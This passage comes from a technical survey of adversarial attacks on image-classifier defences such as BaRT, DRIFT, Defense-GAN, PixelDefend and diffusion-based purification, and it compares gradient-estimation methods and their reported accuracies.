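This argument explains why a gradient exists, but it doesn't show that the averaged classifier is easy to fool. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds Gaussian noise to the image and takes a majority vote over many predictions, with a mathematical guarantee that small enough changes can't alter the result. The argument also doesn't determine the size of r. Random draws can give the same answer while their gradients point in quite different directions, and the attacker then needs many more draws.

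### Whether the attacks needed EOT

Gao and colleagues reran earlier attacks with a single draw per step. They kept the original code and changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | With EOT: gradients computed | Success | Without EOT: gradients computed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
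| SAP | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* concludes that most of these defences aren't random enough to stop ordinary PGD. An attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness, because each step uses a new draw and the errors partly cancel. Results in the paper's appendix fit this explanation, since PGD without EOT worked better with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones.

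The table has some weaknesses as evidence. The SAP row reuses the 2018 attack code, so it may inherit the implementation error. The defence in the resizing row makes one prediction per image, and fooling it once is easier than fooling it ten times out of ten. But the main result is convincing, and *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against its own random defence.

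EOT does help when there is more noise. Gao and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing on ImageNet, aiming for a chosen wrong class with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of pixel values, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time when it used the same 1,000 gradients for 1,000 single-draw steps.

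### Randomness and invariance

A classifier is invariant to a defence's randomness if it always gives the same answer for the transformed image as for the original. Gao and colleagues point out that a perfectly invariant classifier gets no protection, since the defended and undefended models give identical answers. Defenders still train for invariance, because a network that has not been trained on transformed images misclassifies too many of them.

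Gao and colleagues showed the trade-off with a toy problem that has one input number. The two classes have means of −1 and +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move the input by 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of those correct answers that survive the attack | Share of all inputs that survive |
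|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random defence, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random defence, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness by the middle column, which falls as the classifier regains its invariance, but the last column stays the same. In this example, the defence protects no extra inputs on balance. It only makes more mistakes before the attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attack to change. This supports their view that the apparent robustness comes from errors, but it also means that the trade-off here depends on how one measures robustness.

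Their experiments on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, show a similar pattern. They applied up to six random transformations to the images. Further training on transformed images raised accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

The results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 are less clear-cut. With a standard deviation of 0.25, training on noisy images raised accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success rate of targeted attacks from 1.1% to 29.5%. But 14.7% is close to guessing among ten classes, so there was hardly a working classifier to attack before this training, and most targeted attacks still failed after it.

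An accurate defence only has to be invariant on ordinary images. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an accurate defence that is unpredictable on adversarial images, an idea Gao and colleagues suggest for future work.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019, as a reply to EOT. BaRT adds more randomness by applying a random selection of transformations in a random order, with random settings for each. The transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and colour changes. Choosing five of 25 transformations in order gives about 6.4 million sequences, before counting the random settings.

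Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT's robust accuracy was 24 times higher than adversarial training's. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they had tested BaRT against a combination of EOT and BPDA. Those were the right kinds of attack, but the problem was the stand-ins, small neural networks they had trained to imitate each transformation.

BaRT's official code isn't public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked it on Imagenette, using EOT and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They varied only the derivative between attacks.

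| Derivative used for the transformations | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-in networks (identity for a few) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, stand-in elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact | not applicable | 26.1% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than assuming that the transformations do nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several explanations. Each output pixel of a stand-in depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it can't reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224 × 224 image much further. The stand-ins were also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they receive images that other transformations have already altered. And since the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of several transformations together,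 one bad stand-in can make the whole gradient inaccurate. Averaging over more draws reduces noise in the gradient but doesn't correct this bias.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger defence from differentiable transformations, tuning the transformations' settings to maximise robustness. The usual EOT attack left it with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette. Their attack reduced this to 6.3% by using the averaged logits, a change to how gradients pass through the network, and an optimiser that combines several momentum terms, which carry part of each earlier step into the next. The new optimiser alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum reduced it only to 51%.

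Gao and colleagues found EOT mostly unnecessary, while Sitawarin and colleagues found it far too weak. But both results suggest that averaging within a step matters less than how the attack combines information across steps. An attack can do this implicitly with small steps or directly with momentum. It may take a long time, since the attack on the tuned defence needed more than 1,000 iterations before accuracy levelled off.

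On CIFAR-10, the gap was much smaller, with 33.8% accuracy under the usual attack and 29.9% under the new one. An adversarially trained network without random transformations kept 45.3% accuracy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion, that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is included for a principled reason.

### DRIFT and gradients that disagree

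Guesmi and Shafique (2025) try to make r large in *DRIFT*. DRIFT places four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training keeps the classifier accurate with every filter but penalises filters whose gradients align. Guesmi and Shafique argue that averaging the resulting gradients gives an attacker an incoherent signal.

A ResNet image classifier with DRIFT reportedly keeps 60.2% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD with BPDA and EOT, at a budget of 4/255, but only 53.8% with EOT alone. This makes sense because the filters are differentiable, so BPDA replaces a correct derivative with an approximate one. Resistance to BPDA is therefore weak evidence that the defence is robust.

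A bigger problem is that the main attack used five draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique's own test on another network, a vision transformer, shows that five is too few.

| Draws per step | Accuracy at ε = 4/255 | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 38.6% | 18.5% |

Accuracy is still falling at 20 draws. But with only four filters, an attacker can get the exact average gradient without sampling, by computing the gradient through each filter once. This takes less computation than five random draws, which miss at least one filter about 77% of the time.

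Gradients that point in different directions can still have a useful average. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. Their average makes an angle of 60 degrees with each of them, so a small step along it raises the loss for every filter, at half the rate of a step designed for that filter alone. The gradients would have to oppose one another to cancel out, but DRIFT's training discourages this because it penalises the squared cosine between them, which is smallest when they are perpendicular. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem doesn't cover this attack either, because it limits how well an adversarial example made for one filter transfers to the others, while EOT attacks all of them together.

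DRIFT may still make the classifier harder to fool, since halving the rate at which the loss rises hinders an attack with a fixed budget. But all of these results come from its designers' own tests, and it is unclear whether anyone else has attacked it. Until someone runs a long attack with the exact four-filter average, even the 38.6% is best read as a loose upper bound.

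## Defense-GAN: searching among images the defence should leave unchanged

Every step of Defense-GAN is differentiable, as DRIFT's filters are. The attacker has difficulty because the gradient must pass back through hundreds of steps in a row.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) bases its defence on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, and the other network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A generator trained only on clean images should be able to produce something close to any clean image, but not the fine pattern of an adversarial change.

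To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. There is no formula for the best code, so the defence takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the result closest to x.

Suppose a generator has one latent number and makes two-pixel images G(z) = (z, 1 − z). The two-pixel classifier from earlier sections has a margin of 40x₁ − 30x₂ − 10 and classifies (0.6, 0.4) correctly. An attacker who darkens both pixels, to (0.54, 0.39), lowers the margin to −0.1 and fools the undefended classifier. But the nearest image the generator can make is (0.575, 0.425), which has a margin of 0.25 and is classified correctly.

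### Differentiating through a long loop

An attacker can treat the whole search as one very deep network and differentiate through every step, a method called unrolling. If a loop applies a step s over and over, starting from u₀, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps:

$$\frac{du_L}{du_0} = s'(u_{L-1})\cdot s'(u_{L-2})\cdots s'(u_0)$$

The gradient vanishes if each of 200 factors is 0.95, because their product is about 0.00004, and explodes if each is 1.05, because the product is then about 17,000. With many variables, the factors are matrices, and the gradient can vanish in some directions while it explodes in others.

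Defense-GAN's loop differs slightly from this, because it compares its result with x at every step. For one latent number and one pixel, let D_t be the derivative of the code after t steps with respect to x. Then

$$D_{t+1} = a_t D_t + 2\eta\, G'(z_t), \qquad a_t = 1 - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial z^2}\big(G(z_t)-x\big)^2$$

where η is the step size. Each step adds a new term and multiplies the old ones by a_t. If a_t is always 0.95, the first steps' contributions vanish but the last steps' survive, so the gradient settles at a sensible value. This happens with the two-pixel generator, where unrolling gives a correct gradient. But a real generator is curved, and the search may cross regions where the second derivative is negative. There a_t is greater than 1, and the old terms grow.

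The derivative can also be wrong while the search is going well. In *The Curse of Unrolling*, Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) analysed gradient descent on quadratic functions and found that early progress towards the minimum is a poor guide to the derivative's accuracy. For example, suppose the error remaining after t steps is aᵗ, with a = 0.95, and a small change to the image alters a. The error shrinks at every step, but its derivative with respect to the image is proportional to t·aᵗ⁻¹, which rises from 1 at the first step to about 7.5 at the twentieth, then falls to 0.007 by the two-hundredth.

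*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that leaving the early iterations out of the derivative reduces this problem and saves memory, since full unrolling has to store the result of every step (*Tutorial on amortized optimization*, 2022). An attacker might therefore do better by differentiating through only the last few steps of Defense-GAN. However, these papers are about training and tuning models, and their guarantees need conditions that a GAN's generator may not meet.

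### The original evaluation

Samangouei and colleagues presented the loop as an advantage because it makes gradient-based attacks difficult. They unrolled it in their own white-box attacks. The strongest was Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, run for 100 iterations with no limit on the size of the change. Under this attack, accuracy on MNIST was between 91.6% and 98.9%, depending on the classifier.

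Athalye and colleagues say the same evaluation reached 30% misclassification on the most vulnerable model and under 5% on the strongest. The 30% figure doesn't match the MNIST results, where the highest error rate is 8.4%, so it may come from another dataset or an earlier version of the paper. The attack was failing at any of these rates. With no limit on how much the image can change, an attacker can turn a 3 into a 7, so a working attack should succeed every time.

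The transfer results also suggest masked gradients. With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 0.3, all four classifiers kept at least 95.6% accuracy under white-box attack, but only 88.4% to 93.6% on examples made on a substitute model. The secrecy of the random starting codes can't explain this gap, because Samangouei and colleagues gave the codes to the white-box attacker and reported that doing so made little difference.

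They also found that one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box attack with 200 steps in the loop but only 94.7% with 25, and concluded that a longer loop made the defence more robust. But a shorter loop reconstructs clean images less well. A different classifier's accuracy without an attack was 92.7% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200, so the gain may have little to do with the attack.

### Fixed points and reparameterisation

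Projecting an image onto the set of images that a generator can make, and then projecting the result again, changes nothing the second time. Every image in the set is therefore a fixed point of an ideal projection g, meaning that g returns it unchanged. Reparameterisation uses this fact. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then

$$f\big(g(h(z))\big) = f\big(h(z)\big)$$

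and the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to z without differentiating g at all. For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice for h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples by solving

$$\min_z\ \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier picks a wrong class, and c sets how much this counts against staying close to x. They started from the code whose image is closest to x. Each iteration differentiates through the generator once and never through the loop, so they could run 50,000 iterations per image in under a minute.

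BPDA with the identity function assumes that the defence barely changes images near the attacker's image, even where this is false. Reparameterisation searches only images that an ideal projection would leave unchanged. The attack's success then depends on whether any of these images are adversarial and close enough to x.

In the two-pixel example, the generator can make the adversarial example from the first section, (0.57, 0.43), because the pixels sum to 1. An ideal projection therefore returns it unchanged.

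On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found such an image every time. The mean distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. These figures are ℓ2 norms divided by the number of pixels (784), so the norms themselves are about 2.1 and 1.45.

The increase of about 46% in distortion probably overstates how much an ideal Defense-GAN would protect a classifier, because the distance from x to G(z) includes the generator's error in reproducing x. An attacker could avoid most of this error by adding only the difference between two generated images to x. If G(z₀) is the generated image closest to x, then x + G(z) − G(z₀) projects exactly to G(z) when the generator is linear, and may project close to G(z) when the generator is only slightly curved.

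### What the real projection does

The same attack fails on the actual Defense-GAN. Given the adversarial image, the defence outputs a different generated image, because 200 or even 20,000 steps of gradient descent don't necessarily find the code the attacker used. The condition g(h(z)) = h(z) therefore holds only approximately. Athalye and colleagues write that the projection moves the adversarial image off the generator's range, but that can't be quite right, since the defence always outputs an image the generator has made.

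A small error in the defence's search can be enough to make an attack fail. Suppose the two-pixel defence receives (0.57, 0.43), starts at z = 0.9, and removes 5% of the remaining error at each step. After 100 steps it has reached z = 0.572, where the margin is about 0.04 and the classifier is right. After 200 steps, the remaining error is too small to matter and the attack succeeds. An attack that minimises distortion is especially likely to fail this way, because it tends to stop just past the decision boundary.

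So Defense-GAN resists attack partly because its search is imperfect. In Samangouei and colleagues' results, a search of 25 steps reconstructs clean images poorly. Increasing the number of steps from 400 to 1,600 raises accuracy on clean images from 98.7% to 99.6%, but lowers accuracy on transferred adversarial examples from 93.3% to 90.8%, because the more thorough search starts to reproduce the adversarial noise.

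Against the real projection, Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which left 55% accuracy at a distortion of 0.0051. They report a matching success rate of 45% in the main text but 50% in an appendix. The distortion budget was also generous, corresponding to an ℓ2 norm of 4.0, almost three times the mean distortion needed to fool the undefended classifier.

### PixelDefend

BPDA did much better against PixelDefend, which also tries to return an image to the set of probable ones. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) found that adversarial images usually have a much lower probability than clean ones under a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value from the values before it. The defence goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a set distance, which was 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 replacements.

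Song and colleagues tried unrolling this process too. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged after about ten hours of computation per hundred images. They also argued that adversarial examples for the combined system would be hard to find because the PixelCNN's probability is difficult to optimise by gradient descent, and because the direction that makes an image more probable has little to do with the direction that fools the classifier.

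Both would be obstacles for an attacker who had to find a probable image. With BPDA and the identity function, the real purifier produces the probable image, and the attacker only has to make that image fool the classifier. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 9%, from the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

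"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" doesn't explain why BPDA was used against PixelDefend instead of reparameterisation. A likely reason is that PixelDefend's PixelCNN chooses pixel values one at a time from 256 levels, so it provides no ready-made smooth function h to search with.

The reason the identity worked so well is less obvious. PixelDefend can move a pixel twice as far as the attacker can, so the bound on the average slope from the thermometer section allows an error of about 4, which is too large to guarantee anything. But the purifier predicts each value from values it has already purified, so the attacker's image only sets the range of levels allowed for each value. A small change to a pixel has no direct effect if the most probable level is well inside the range, but if the purifier is limited to a level at the edge, its output changes by the same amount as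 the input. The identity is correct for pixels at the edge of their range, and an attack over thousands of pixels may succeed as long as enough of them are in that position.

BPDA's identity approximation is harder to justify for projection onto a GAN's range. Projection discards any change that points out of the range, but BPDA still uses part of the perturbation budget on such changes. If the classifier's gradient were spread evenly over all 784 directions and the generator had 100 latent numbers, the cosine similarity between BPDA's direction and the useful direction within the range would be only √(100/784) ≈ 0.36. This might explain part of the gap between 9% and 55%, but the two results also come from different datasets and distance measures.

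### The Robust Manifold Defense

In the slides for his talk on the survey, Carlini (2018) suggested Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues had been working on a nearly identical defence in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), and a 2019 revision of that paper answered the challenge.

Jalal and colleagues began with an attack that searches for two codes, z and z′, whose images are close together but get different labels. They report that it reduced the accuracy of their own version of the defence to 0%. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, 57% of the valid pairs got different labels when the classifier received the generated images directly, but none did when the real projection was used. They blamed the imperfect projection, as Athalye and colleagues had.

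To break Defense-GAN itself, they allowed for this error. For a given test image x, they searched for a code that solves

$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\lVert\tau\rVert_2}\Big),\,y\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2}{784}\le 0.0051$$

Here C is the classifier, 𝓛 is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, and τ is Gaussian noise, which the formula rescales to length σ. Each step averages over 100 draws of τ. The attack therefore favours images whose close neighbours also fool the classifier, so the classifier will still be wrong if the defence returns a slightly different image.

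Jalal and colleagues call this a combination of their latent search with EOT. However, the noise stands in for the projection's error, not for the defence's own randomness, which comes from the starting codes. Adding the noise lets the attacker leave the projection out of both the forward and the backward pass. Leaving it out failed completely against PixelDefend, but can work here because the search stays among images that the projection barely changes.

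| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Projection | Distortion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling the loop | Real, 200 steps | No limit | 91.6–98.9% |
| Reparameterisation | Ideal | Mean 0.0027 | 0% |
| BPDA | Real | 0.0051 | 55% |
| Reparameterisation with noise | Real, 20,000 steps | At most 0.0051 | 3% |
| Reparameterisation with noise | Real, 200 steps | At most 0.0051 | 5% |

The 3% result shows that most of the 55% of images that survived BPDA could still be attacked successfully within the budget. BPDA had failed on them because the identity approximation gave a poor direction.

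The 5% figure is slightly less certain. With only 200 steps, the reconstructions vary so much from run to run that Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image, from 1 to 3.5, whereas 0.5 had been enough before. If they counted an image as broken when any of the six attempts worked, some successes may be due to chance, because the defence is random.

*Obfuscated Gradients* therefore contains no working defence that reparameterisation broke on its own, and the later attack isn't quite an example either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits the break to a search over the generator's images, but the attack also used noise. Without noise, the search had failed in both papers when the real projection was in place. The search still did something BPDA couldn't, and the noise was needed only to make up for the difference between the ideal projection and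 the real one.

The same approach could work against other purifiers that have a latent code. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, use generators with several codes, some controlling the overall image and others the fine detail. An attacker could search over these codes too, and the attack would work as long as the purifier returned the resulting images nearly unchanged.

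Such an attack also has to stay close to a real image. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, made this point about a paper whose attack searched a GAN's output for any misclassified image, without requiring it to be close to an original. The reviewer called the paper's results against certified defences and adversarial training "somewhat misleading", since those defences were designed to resist attacks that stay close to an original image. Jalal and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every distance from an MNIST test image.

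If projection is weak because the generator's range contains adversarial examples, a defender can try to train the classifier to handle them. *The Robust Manifold Defense* takes its name from this defence. Jalal and colleagues took an adversarially trained MNIST network, found 50 pairs of similar images that it labelled differently, and adjusted the network to make its outputs agree for each pair. They then ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated the cycle about ten times. They compared the result with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant of it, under a 40-step PGD attack.

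| Training method | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| Adversarial training with generated pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

Jalal and colleagues present the last figure as a strength, because they had trained the network only for a budget of 1.5. But a much larger budget should make an attack much more successful, and here it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of masked gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps gave almost the same accuracy, but more steps don't help if the gradient is misleading. A transfer attack from one of the other two networks would be a better test.

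## Diffusion purification: a defence that obstructs gradients in three ways

Since 2022, many purifiers have used diffusion models instead of GANs. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither network needs adversarial examples in training.

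*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists three obstacles an attacker faces in computing the gradient of such a defence. The denoising network runs a hundred times or more, so the defence is like a network with thousands of layers, and its gradient may vanish or explode. Storing the results of all those layers takes more memory than a graphics card has. And the noise is different every time, so the gradient changes from run to run.

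### Adding and removing noise

DiffPure adds all its noise in one go. If n is Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. A diffusion model typically has 1,000 noise levels, and on CIFAR-10 DiffPure goes up to level 100, where a_t is about 0.9 on the usual schedule. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times the 0.031 by which the attacker may change each value.

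The defence then goes back down one level at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{b_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-b_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,n_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here n_θ is a neural network that estimates the noise in x_t, b_t is the ratio a_t/a_{t−1}, and σ_t z_t is a small amount of fresh noise. Each step removes a small part of the estimated noise and adds the fresh noise, which leaves the image slightly less noisy.

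The added noise is meant to mask the adversarial change so that the denoiser removes both. Comparing the noise with the attack pixel by pixel overstates the noise's effect, because the attacker's changes work together while the noise in different pixels mostly cancels out. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the ℓ2 length of typical PGD changes as about 1.08. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.16 along any single direction, so the adversarial change is more than six times as large. The denoising steps must therefore account for most of the defence's effect.

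### Three ways to compute the gradient

Most of the researchers who proposed diffusion purifiers avoided the long gradient calculation and tested their defences using BPDA with the identity function. Nie and colleagues went further and used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising steps as an approximation to a continuous process. Ignoring the random part, this process follows an equation dx/dt = f(x, t). If λ(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the image at time t, then

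$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda$$

The attacker starts with the gradient at the classifier's input and solves this equation backwards in time to get the gradient at the original image. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the attacker recomputes the intermediate images by running the process in reverse instead of storing them.

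In theory this gives the exact gradient of the continuous process, but a computer must take finite steps, and the errors can build up. Suppose a process shrinks a number by 10% at each step. The simplest way to reverse it adds 10% at each step, but 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99, so after 100 steps forwards and 100 back, only 37% of the original number remains. With similar errors in the reconstructed images, the attacker would compute derivatives at the wrong images. Purifiers may be especially prone to this, since a process that shrinks the differences between images enlarges errors when it runs in reverse.

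Checkpointing avoids the problem by storing the image after every step, but not the much larger set of values inside the denoising network. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time with the same noise, computing its derivative and freeing the memory before moving on. This gives the exact gradient of the steps the defence actually took, but requires running each step twice. Kang and colleagues found that memory use stayed almost constant for up to 1,000 steps. An earlier attack that stored everything could not run 30 steps on the same graphics card.

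Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a method that needs less computation. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they attacked a shortened copy of the defence, which they call a surrogate process. They differentiated through all of it by ordinary back-propagation. The surrogate replaces the real defence on both the forward and backward passes, an approach that worked badly against thermometer encoding. It probably works here because the shortened purifier still produces realistic images, so the classifier receives the kind of input it was trained on.

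They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using 200 PGD steps and averaging over 20 random draws per step.

| Defence | Source of the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Back-propagation through a 20-step copy | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Back-propagation through a 10-step copy | 50.12% |
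| DiffPure, 100 steps | Back-propagation through a 4-step copy | 62.93% |
| Version without fresh noise, 10 steps | Adjoint method | 70.47% |
| Version without fresh noise, 10 steps | Back-propagation through all 10 steps | 35.96% |
| Version without fresh noise, 10 steps | Back-propagation through a 4-step copy | 36.41% |

The comparison is fairest for the version without fresh noise, because both methods differentiate the same ten steps. Back-propagation lowers accuracy by 34 percentage points more than the adjoint method does, so the adjoint gradient must have been poor. Even a four-step copy gave better directions than the adjoint method applied to the full DiffPure.

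Lee and Kim found the same fault in SODEF, a defence that passes a classifier's features through a continuous process to stabilise them. SODEF seemed to raise robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but robust accuracy was only 49.28% when the attack used back-propagation, so the defence had made the classifier slightly less robust.

Back-propagation still takes a lot of memory and time. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory. They estimated that one experiment with 30 steps would take almost ten days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card, even though each experiment used only 512 images.

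### What direct gradients did to four purifiers

Lee and Kim also attacked three other purifiers whose designers had relied on BPDA. These tests are independent because Lee and Kim had no part in designing any of the four defences below.

| Defence | How it purifies an image | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adds noise and removes it in 100 steps | 81.45% | 46.84% (shortened copy) |
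| GDMP | Four rounds of adding and removing noise, while pulling the result towards the input | 75.59% | 24.06% (shortened copy) |
| ADP | Adds noise and takes up to eight denoising steps | 66.91% | 33.48% (full defence) |
| DISCO | Predicts each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings, without diffusion | 47.18% | 0% (full defence) |

The comparison slightly favours back-propagation, which ran for 200 iterations on the first three defences, while BPDA ran for 100. But the extra iterations are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

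DISCO is the clearest failure. It is deterministic and has a usable derivative, so its designers could have differentiated through it. Instead they used BPDA, which replaced a correct derivative with a wrong one and made the defence look robust. ADP needs only eight steps, so its full gradient could have been computed too.

GDMP shows how a weak attack can mislead a designer. During denoising, it pulls the image towards the input to preserve the content. But the input also contains the adversarial change, which the pull tends to restore.

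| Pull towards the input in GDMP | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Based on squared pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Based on structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The strongest pull removes most of the defence's robustness, but the first two columns of accuracies make it look like the best choice. In those columns, ordinary accuracy rises by six points and accuracy under attack barely falls.

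The choice of attack matters as well as the choice of gradient. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure against AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that researchers often use to test adversarially trained networks. When Lee and Kim gave it the better gradients from the shortened copy, accuracy was still 63.60%, compared with 46.84% under PGD with EOT, so they recommend PGD with EOT.

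These results also put adversarial training ahead of diffusion purification, reversing the earlier comparison. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences improved robustness, but they had again relied on adjoint gradients. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of a larger adversarially trained network, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

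They also designed a purifier that runs eight rounds, using little noise in the early ones and more in the later ones. It kept 88.40% accuracy under BPDA and 55.82% under their strongest attack. That attack used a shortened copy of the defence with seven denoising steps, while the real defence takes 470, so an attack with exact gradients might well do better.

### Why the identity is a poor stand-in

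The identity suits a purifier that returns roughly the image it receives, but Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers change images substantially. In their test on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, pixel values differed from the originals by at most 0.031 before purification and by up to 0.316 afterwards. The ℓ2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64. If a purifier moves pixels by around 0.3 and the attacker moves them by 0.031, the 2a/s bound from the thermometer section allows an error of about 20 in the average slope, so it guarantees nothing about the identity's direction.

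The purified image is also further from the clean original than the adversarial image was, yet the classifier usually labels it correctly. This contradicts the usual explanation that purification works by moving the image closer to the original.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how different purifiers change a clean photograph. Blurring and JPEG compression left it nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers made larger changes that followed the picture's structure. They argue that this difference is why BPDA works on the simpler purifiers but fails on diffusion.

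Their attack results mostly fit this explanation. They made adversarial examples on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using photographs similar to ImageNet's and a budget of 4/255, then tried them on other purifiers without access to those purifiers' gradients. One version of the attack used the identity in the backward pass, and the other used the small purifier's own derivative.

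| Purifier under attack | Success with the identity | Success with the small purifier's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter (a blur) | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64.0% | 91.2% |

SSNI is an exception, because the identity worked better against it than against JPEG. SSNI adjusts the amount of noise to each image, so it may leave many images closer to their originals than DiffPure does.

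However, whether BPDA works depends on how the purified image changes when the attacker changes the input slightly, which distance alone doesn't determine. A purifier that added 0.3 to every pixel would move images a long way, but the identity would still give the purifier's exact derivative.

Liu and Wei analyse this with a simple model in which clean images follow a Gaussian distribution. A denoising step of size h multiplies a change by 1 − h/σ² in a direction where the images have standard deviation σ. With h = 0.005, each step preserves 99.5% of a change in a direction where images vary a lot (σ = 1), but only 50% of a change in a direction where they hardly vary (σ = 0.1). After ten steps, 95% of the first change and 0.1% of the second remain.

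BPDA uses part of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will remove, as it does against projection onto a GAN's range. Back-propagating through even a short denoiser can distinguish these changes from the ones that survive purification, which would explain why it helps so much. When Wang and colleagues reduced their small purifier to a single denoising step, the attack on DiffPure still succeeded 57.6% of the time.

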